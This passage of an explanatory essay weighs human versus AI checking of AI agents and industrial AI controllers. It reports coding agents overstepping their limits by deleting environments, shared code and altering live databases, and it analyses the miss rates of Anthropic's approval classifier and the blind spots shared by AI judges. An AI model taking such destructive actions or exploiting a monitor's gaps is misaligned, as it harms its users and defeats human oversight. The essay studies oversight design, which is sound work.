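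eWeek also reports that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after its coding tool Kiro deleted and recreated an entire environment. This press account describes the same kind of shortcut as the shop's agent takes, replacing something instead of repairing it. Anthropic has first-hand records of similar behaviour. Its internal incident log includes an agent that tried to change the structure of a live database, and another that misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, in which the model tries to help but does more than the user intended.

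### Replacing the approver with a classifier

In Anthropic's "auto mode", an AI classifier handles most approvals by deciding whether to allow or block each action. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and small-team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the mode to most of its other Claude apps.

The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without going through the classifier, because reading changes nothing and a developer can reverse the edits. Most other commands, including the shop's deletion, go to the classifier. It first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking. If that check blocks the action, the classifier runs a slower one, which may allow it.

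The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. The agent therefore can't influence the classifier by arguing that a deletion is safe, and malicious instructions on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. This design follows advice from process plants to give a checker different information than the person who did the work had. But the classifier may lack information about where a detail came from. If the agent names a job to cancel, for instance, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

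When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic's article on how it built the system gives these error rates:

| Test | First decision only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions allowed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
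| Artificial attempts to leak data allowed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested only 52 real overeager actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It could also be higher for dangerous actions in general, because the sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, not those that nobody noticed.

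In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user at a shop who says "clean up the orders table" may want the agent to correct a few entries, but the classifier could treat this as permission to delete the table. Someone who knew the shop would be much less likely to make that mistake.

When dangerous actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the rates in the table, the classifier would block about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only those 48 would have far more time for each than if they had to read all 10,000, but they would never see the two dangerous actions that the classifier allowed.

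Anthropic also ran the classifier on the 1,053 commands it had planted in the testers' sessions. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so using both checks on every command would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone.

These counts also provide a rare measurement of dependence between a person and a machine. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% (six of 116) of those it allowed. If the two checks had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. This dependence is slightly above the level classed as high in THERP, although the testers never saw the classifier's decisions. The most likely explanation is that some commands look harmless to both people and machines.

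Evidence from real work also favours auto mode but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, such as changes to live databases. A fairer test would assign the mode at random. Comparisons of one-person and two-person trains have the same problem when the two-person trains run on harder routes.

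Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned all of these tests, so independent tests would be valuable, but its conclusions are fairly modest. It says auto mode is safer than a typical user's handling of requests, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also accepts in its earlier article that someone who carefully reads every request may be worse off with the classifier.

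### AI models that make the same mistakes

The classifier in the first version of auto mode was a Claude model checking other Claude models. If it shared their blind spots, it would add less protection than its accuracy suggested.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. The data came from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other, Helm, covering 71. On Helm, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

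Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so their measure differs from dependence. It matters when a company compares two models' answers and investigates any disagreement, because the company would notice a problem only if the wrong answers differed.

For example, suppose that two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and that both are wrong on 10%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, comparing them leaves undetected errors on 6% of all questions, about a threefold reduction. If the models made mistakes independently and chose wrong answers at random, as on Helm, about 1.3% would go undetected, a 15-fold reduction.

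Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so choosing another supplier does not guarantee different mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

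Some of this similarity may come from the questions. Two models with little else in common can choose the same tempting wrong answer. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right one will appear to have made the same mistake, which would make accurate models in particular look more alike.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy. This is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure is

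κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means two models agree no more often than that, and a score of 1 means they always agree. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer, so it can distinguish a confident choice from a near tie.

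Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Accuracy explained part of this, because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

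Kim and colleagues found a related problem with models that judge another model's answer by comparing it with their own. These judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and underrated stronger models because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong. An older model checking a newer agent at the shop might therefore reject a good repair as well as accept a bad one.

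Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, today's best models may be less useful as checks on one another than their accuracy suggests. But both papers used models from early 2025 or earlier and relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, so their figures don't apply directly to a current model reviewing a database command. Two models that make the same mistake about chemistry, for instance, won't necessarily both overlook a deletion.

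A company could plant errors to measure how often its own models miss the same ones, as described earlier for two people. If they often do, a different kind of check may help more than a third model. For example, a simple program could refuse any command that would delete more than 100 orders, however convincing the agent's reasons were.

### Judging whether work is good

Spotting a dangerous command is easier than deciding whether a plan is wise. The shop's reviewer might have to judge whether the database needs a new structure, and there may be no quick test for that.

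*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, and models had to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, performed close to chance (50%), although they did well on general tests of agents.

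With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so even the best result is only weak evidence of any skill. The researchers' preferences are not necessarily correct either. Their agreement was only about 53% before they discussed the proposals, and rose to 68% after they talked in pairs and the organisers kept only the judgements that people felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores raised it further.

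The human advantage therefore applies to cases where experts had time to talk and reached a confident view. A senior engineer who glances at a proposal between meetings might do little better than the models. Some disagreements arose because one person misread a proposal, which a short conversation can correct. Letting reviewers talk may help more here than keeping them strictly independent, as with the pairs of nurses in simulated emergencies.

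### The case for fewer approvals

If people refuse only one dangerous request in seven, most approval steps provide little protection and take a lot of time. They can also lead people to switch off protection altogether, and for those users the realistic alternative to a classifier is no check. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approvals switched off, and that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers to do the same.

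Fatigue also does not affect a classifier. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's performance stayed the same however long the session lasted, while the testers' refusals fell by about two thirds. Telling the testers to concentrate might have helped for a while, but on-screen reminders to verify did not help Skitka's students.

The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted to keep some approvals. About 65% wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were unclear. At the shop, a developer would then get a few requests a day and have time to read them. Each would show how many orders the command would delete and whether a backup existed.

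The most serious objection to relying on a machine checker is that people may lose the skill to replace it. Gan and Gan (2026) raise this objection in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, using a mathematical model in which an organisation decides how much practice to pay for. In the model, a better checker makes human skill less valuable from day to day, so the organisation pays for less practice.

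In their numerical example, an organisation with a weak checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. An organisation with a strong checker detects 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped practising. It then starts retraining, and the gap between the two narrows to six percentage points within ten periods.

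The strong checker can still be the better choice. If errors arrive at a steady rate and detection stays at 21.5% throughout every failure, the organisation with the strong checker catches more errors overall as long as that checker works more than about 81% of the time. Most software is far more reliable than that. But errors may cluster when the checker fails, for example after a major database change that confuses both the agent and the classifier. A silent failure would be worse, since nobody would know to step in.

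The numbers are illustrative, not measured, but there is some evidence of lost skill. Gan and Gan cite a study of doctors who began using AI during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel, to help find growths that can become cancerous. After the doctors started using AI, they found at least one such growth in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain part of the fall.

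To keep an active licence, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every three months and pass an operating test every year. A software company could similarly keep its developers in practice by having them review a sample of commands each week without seeing the classifier's decisions. Some commands should be harmless fakes that look dangerous, like the ones in Anthropic's experiment, so that the company can measure how many its staff still catch.

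## Which arguments for a second person apply to AI

The usual arguments for a second pilot or a conductor assume that the first operator is a person. Each depends on a premise:

| Argument | Premise in a cockpit or cab |
|---|---|
| Independent error detection | A colleague notices some mistakes that the operator doesn't |
| Cover for failure | An operator can collapse, and a colleague can do the whole job |
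| Shared work in emergencies | One person can't do everything in time |
| Alertness | People left alone become bored and sleepy |
| Deterrence and accountability | People take fewer shortcuts in front of a witness, and someone answers for the result |
| Hands on the scene | Some tasks need a person in the right place |
| Preserved skill | People stay able to do the job by doing it |

Some of these premises no longer hold when software does the operator's job, and others matter more. Two useful test cases are a chemical plant in Japan and the online shop whose coding agent was about to delete the shop's orders.

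### An AI in control of a distillation tower

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at Yokkaichi. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators at one purification tower used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while capturing as much waste heat as possible, because conventional automatic controls couldn't do this well enough. ENEOS and Yokogawa, which makes control equipment, gave the job to an AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score highest.

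Engineers trained the AI on a simulator built from plant data and retrained it if its behaviour was hard to explain. For six months it only made recommendations, and operators typed in the settings they accepted. It then took direct control, and in early 2022 it ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover or any substandard product. At one round of adjustments every 15 minutes, this replaced about 3,360 manual rounds. The AI has been in use for more than four years, and the companies report that it cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control.

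Fixed rules limit what the AI can do, the plant's conventional alarms and interlocks still work, and operators can switch the AI off and return to the ordinary controls. The project removed a repetitive task but kept the people who did it.

Yokogawa (2023) says that ending the manual adjustments helped prevent human error and improved safety, but gives no error or accident rates. Yokogawa also sponsored the Control Global article, so this is the companies' own account. Even if it is accurate, four years without a problem caused by the AI would show, at 95% confidence, only that such problems occur less than about once every 16 months on average. This record is good evidence that an AI can handle routine control behind conventional safeguards, but weak evidence about what would happen without them.

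Official advice is more cautious. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. It covers the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, known as operational technology. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and ensuring that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

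The ENEOS controller is not a language model, and it has the recommended fallback. But operators no longer approve each setting, so the fixed limits and interlocks make many of the checks that a person would make under a strict reading of the advice.

### Finding errors

The argument from independent error detection applies to AI if people and software miss different things. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) gives the example of a laboratory where a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant finds 70%. Radpour was responding to researchers who had judged AI models unsafe for laboratory use because the models identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour objects that a lab would use the AI alongside a person, so the important figure is how many hazards both miss.

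If their misses are independent, that figure is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. But it depends heavily on how far the misses overlap:

| Share of the person's misses that the AI also misses | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 6% |
| 65% (high dependence under THERP) | 13% |
| 100% (complete overlap) | 20% |

In the last row, the AI misses everything the person misses, plus some hazards that the person finds, so it adds no protection.

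The person may also become less careful. If the person and the AI miss things independently, the person's detection rate could fall from 80% to about 33% before the pair did worse than the person originally did alone. If the AI misses 65% of what the person misses, a fall to about 69% would cancel the benefit.

Radpour also considers a tired person on a night shift who misses half the hazards. If the person's misses were independent of the AI's, the two together would miss 15%. But tired people may be more likely to defer to the AI. If this person just accepted the AI's list, the pair would miss 30%, which is fewer than the tired person alone would miss but more than a rested one would.

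All these percentages are illustrative. Radpour expects the errors to stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises, and warns that the most dangerous situation is when people defer to it uncritically. The closest measurement, from Anthropic's planted commands, showed high dependence between people and a classifier.

Using several copies of the same AI makes their errors more likely to overlap. Dulac and colleagues describe a three-engined Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil pressure in every engine because mechanics had left the same seals off all three. Similarly, if a company used copies of one controller on ten towers, an unusual batch of raw material could cause the same error in every copy, so another copy would be a poor checker.

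A person is most useful when they have evidence that the AI doesn't. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI's output against other sensor readings, such as temperature or vibration, or against their own senses. At the online shop, the developer could count the orders in the database instead of reading the agent's description of them.

Extra evidence does not help if everyone is working to the wrong requirement, as the Mars Polar Lander's programmers were. If ENEOS's engineers had set the maximum liquid level too high, an operator checking the AI's settings against that limit would approve them. This is a strong objection to employing someone merely to confirm that an AI follows its specification, but a weaker one to keeping someone who knows the process well enough to question the limit.

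### Covering for a failure

Software does not faint or fall asleep, so the most common reasons for a second pilot to take over do not apply. But an AI controller can crash, lose its data or come under attack. It can also become less accurate when conditions no longer resemble its training data, which CISA calls model drift.

Drift is the closest AI equivalent to the subtle incapacitation of a pilot who looks well. A controller that has drifted keeps issuing plausible settings, so it doesn't set off an alarm as a crashed one would. CISA recommends deciding in advance how poor an AI's output can get before the plant reverts to conventional automation. Checking output against a fixed threshold would probably detect gradual drift more reliably than having a person watch a screen for months.

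At the tower, conventional controls can take over from the AI at once, and operators can then adjust the valves. A person is therefore a second backup, needed mainly for failures the conventional controls can't handle, such as a power cut that disables the AI and the sensors together.

The case for human cover at the shop is weak, because the orders page can stay broken overnight if the agent crashes. Cover becomes important when an agent runs something that can't stop, such as a hospital's computer network or ambulance dispatch. Even then, a simpler program that keeps essential functions running may be a better immediate backup than a person who has to read a long log before acting.

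### Emergencies that outrun people

A second pilot helps in an emergency by sharing the work, because each pilot has limited attention. An AI system can often run several tasks at once, so workload alone is a poor reason to put a person beside it. Someone may still have to set priorities, for example by deciding whether to sacrifice a batch of product to protect a pump, or when to tell people nearby to stay indoors.

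The main obstacle to human review of an AI's commands is time. CISA warns that when an AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Suppose an agent issues one command a second and a person needs 20 seconds to read and understand each. One reviewer can check 5% of the commands, and two can check 10%. Checking them all would take 20 people, so slowing the agent down or limiting what it can do is more practical than adding a second reviewer.

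A plant can limit required approvals to points where a person has time to think. If an AI is changing the control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state as triggers for bringing in a person. An operator might approve a move from normal running to a higher production rate, but not each small valve movement. Where shutting down is the safe response, the AI and the interlocks should be able to do it without approval, and a person should approve the restart.

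Approval is also more valuable when nobody can undo the action. A developer can restore deleted orders if a recent backup exists and the agent can't delete that too, but nobody can retrieve a toxic gas once it has escaped. Some digital actions are also irreversible, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger, and some physical ones can be reversed. An operator can usually correct a slightly wrong valve setting a few minutes later.

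Suppose a plant's AI makes 10,000 changes a month, 20 of them irreversible. If two people each spend 15 minutes reviewing each irreversible change, they need a total of ten hours a month. Reviewing all the changes this way would take 5,000 hours. The 20 are hard to identify beforehand because a sequence of small, reversible changes can lead to an irreversible release from a tank. A limit on the tank's pressure would cover that case, whichever changes caused it.

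### Staying alert

An AI doesn't need a colleague to keep it awake, but the people supervising it may need a colleague more than they did before. Operators at the tower used to have a reason to look at the process about 48 times in a 12-hour shift, because they had to adjust the valves. Yokogawa considers the end of this work a benefit and reports less mental stress. That is plausible, but the experience of train drivers and lone pilots shows that people can also become sleepier when their job gets easier.

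A second operator might help, but giving one operator useful work might be cheaper. The operator could inspect equipment, test alarms, or predict the next hour's readings and compare them with the actual readings. These tasks would also produce evidence about whether the AI was working properly.

Nobody at the shop has to stay awake if the agent can wait. It could work overnight on a copy of the website and leave risky changes for the developer to review in the morning. A chemical process that runs continuously can't wait for review, so the alertness argument is much stronger for plants than for most coding agents.

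### Deterrence and responsibility

A safety driver is less likely to watch television on shift if a colleague is in the vehicle, partly because the colleague might report it. An AI has no job to lose, so developers have to prevent bad behaviour through training, restricted access and testing. A human witness can still deter the people around the AI, such as a manager who wants to raise a safety limit to meet a production target.

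Records can replace some of what a witness would remember. CISA recommends logging an AI's inputs and outputs and giving the AI an identity separate from those of human users. Investigators could then tell whether the AI or an operator opened a valve. A log deters people only if somebody reads it, as Uber's unwatched recordings of its test drivers showed.

CISA holds that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, the protection of people and property from the equipment. This is a good reason to name someone who can refuse or stop an AI system, but it only weakly supports requiring another person to sign off. An operator who has 20 seconds to approve a complicated change can be blamed for it without having had a real chance to prevent it, and a second operator with the same 20 seconds would add little.

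### The EU's two-person rule

European law requires a second person in one narrow case. Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation using remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The Commission's *Recital 17* explains that such systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. An example is a camera system that compares shoppers' faces with a list of banned customers.

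Suppose such a system wrongly flags ten people a day and a reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. With one reviewer, the shop would stop one innocent person a day. A second, independent reviewer would reduce this to one every ten days. But the software picks out people who look alike, so two reviewers may well make the same mistake about the same face. If the second reviewer were wrong about half of the faces the first got wrong, the shop would still stop an innocent person every other day.

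Requiring both people to agree also means they will reject more correct matches. If each independently rejects 10% of correct matches, the pair will reject 19%. This is a reasonable trade where a false match could lead to a wrongful accusation, but it would be a bad one for a fire alarm.

"Separately" suggests that each person should make their own judgement, but a recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows checks that are not very independent. It says that the two people can come from the same organisation and that one can be the person operating the system. If the operator tells a colleague "that's him" before the colleague looks, the second verification is primed, like the checks on the children's wards. An organisation could avoid this by showing each person the images separately and mixing in known false matches.

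The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These exceptions could cover many of the cases where a mistake would be most serious, such as an arrest or a refusal of entry. But waiting for a second reviewer could let a dangerous suspect leave a station. A fast, independent check by someone at another site might address both concerns.

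The rule does not yet apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for this category of high-risk systems. The original date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation also describes a grace period for models already on the market, which lasts as long as their design does not change significantly.

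The two-person rule does not extend to industrial plant or coding agents. Article 14 requires other high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand, override and stop the AI, and remain aware of automation bias, but it does not specify how many people. AI in machinery will come under the EU's separate machinery law, and comparable safety requirements are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

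### Hands on the scene

An AI can close only the valves that have motors. At a chemical plant, somebody may have to free a stuck valve, take a sample, find the source of a smell or help an injured colleague. The argument that a second person is needed for physical work applies to AI almost unchanged from trains and ships, and a better AI model does little to weaken it unless the plant also installs equipment that can do that work.

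For rescue, a team that moves around the site could be more useful than a person stationed beside the AI's screen, provided it can arrive in time. A remote engineer might diagnose a leak as well as anyone on site, but could not put a breathing mask on an unconscious worker.

The main argument against keeping extra people on site is that they are exposed to the hazard. A second person might rescue the first, but might also be killed in a serious release. Suppose a second person halves the chance of a release that would kill everyone nearby. The expected number of deaths stays the same, because the release is half as likely but would kill two people instead of one. The case for having a second person on site is stronger if a release could also reach a nearby town, and weaker if that person could do the same work from a protected room.

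The coding agent at the shop rarely needs a person on site. Someone may have to disconnect a server or fetch an offline backup, but a data centre can usually have staff on call for this instead of employing a person for each agent.

### Keeping people able to take over

The second seat on an airliner also gives future captains experience. A person in the equivalent seat beside an AI learns much less if the AI does all the work. CISA warns that operators may lose the manual skills they need when an AI fails. The petrochemical industry was already losing experienced staff to retirement before ENEOS installed its AI, according to one of the company's managers.

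Gan and Gan, whose paper appeared in September 2026, call the skill at risk "verification capacity", meaning people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without their usual automated checker. In their model, three sources of evidence add together: what anyone can see without special training (B), human skill (K) and the automated checker (C). If people wrongly reject 5% of good work, the share of errors they detect is

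Φ(√(B + K + C) − 1.645)

where Φ converts a score on the normal, or bell-shaped, curve into a probability. When the checker fails, C is zero. The table uses the paper's own values for B and C to work out what one extra unit of skill is worth to an organisation with 2.46 units.

| Automated checker | Errors detected now | With one more unit of skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not working | 50.0% | 61.1% | 11.1 points |
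| Intermediate | 91.1% | 93.5% | 2.3 points |
| Strongest | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

Extra training is therefore valuable when the checker fails but nearly worthless on an ordinary day with a strong checker, so organisations in the model cut back on practice even though their managers know that skills fade. They cut back further if other people suffer most of the harm. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears all the harm from its errors detects 50% of them when the checker first fails, while one that bears only 30% of the harm detects 23%.

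Retraining after a failure may come too late. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to have an effect. To keep at least 1 unit of skill until then, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 units. If training took ten months, they would need about 2.58.

The model assumes, for simplicity, that human and automated evidence is independent, that everyone knows when the checker has failed, and that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker is working. Gan and Gan also acknowledge that some tools make expert judgement more valuable, in which case a better tool might encourage training. Nobody has yet measured how quickly people lose the ability to check an AI's work in a particular job.

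The recommendations do not depend on the exact numbers. An organisation should decide which kinds of error its staff must be able to detect without the checker, and what share of those errors they must detect. It should then test staff on planted errors with and without the checker, and count false alarms, since anyone can detect every error by rejecting everything. Staff would need a minimum amount of unaided practice and regular tests, and those who fell below the standard would work under supervision until they met it again.

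The organisation also has to record the practice, as an example from aviation shows. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so.

These requirements may be affordable. In the paper's example, guaranteeing that staff could always detect at least half of errors did not raise costs with the two weaker checkers and raised them by about 15% with the strongest. But the tests would have to be fairly large. With 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, an organisation could tell very good checkers from mediocre ones but would miss a small decline from one period to the next.

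Gan and Gan themselves raise the strongest objection, which is that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can safely delay the work, suspend the service or use another adequate check. The shop could stop changing its live database until the classifier was working again. It could also let staff reject more of the doubtful changes for a while. In the paper's example, accepting false alarms on 20% of good work instead of 5% raises detection by the least practised staff from 21.5% to 50.6%.

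A chemical plant often has less freedom to stop, because shutting down can itself be hazardous and a false alarm can cause an unnecessary shutdown. The case for preserving operators' skills is therefore stronger there, but it supports giving them practice rather than keeping a particular number of people in the control room. At Yokkaichi, operators could practise on the simulator that the companies built to train the AI.
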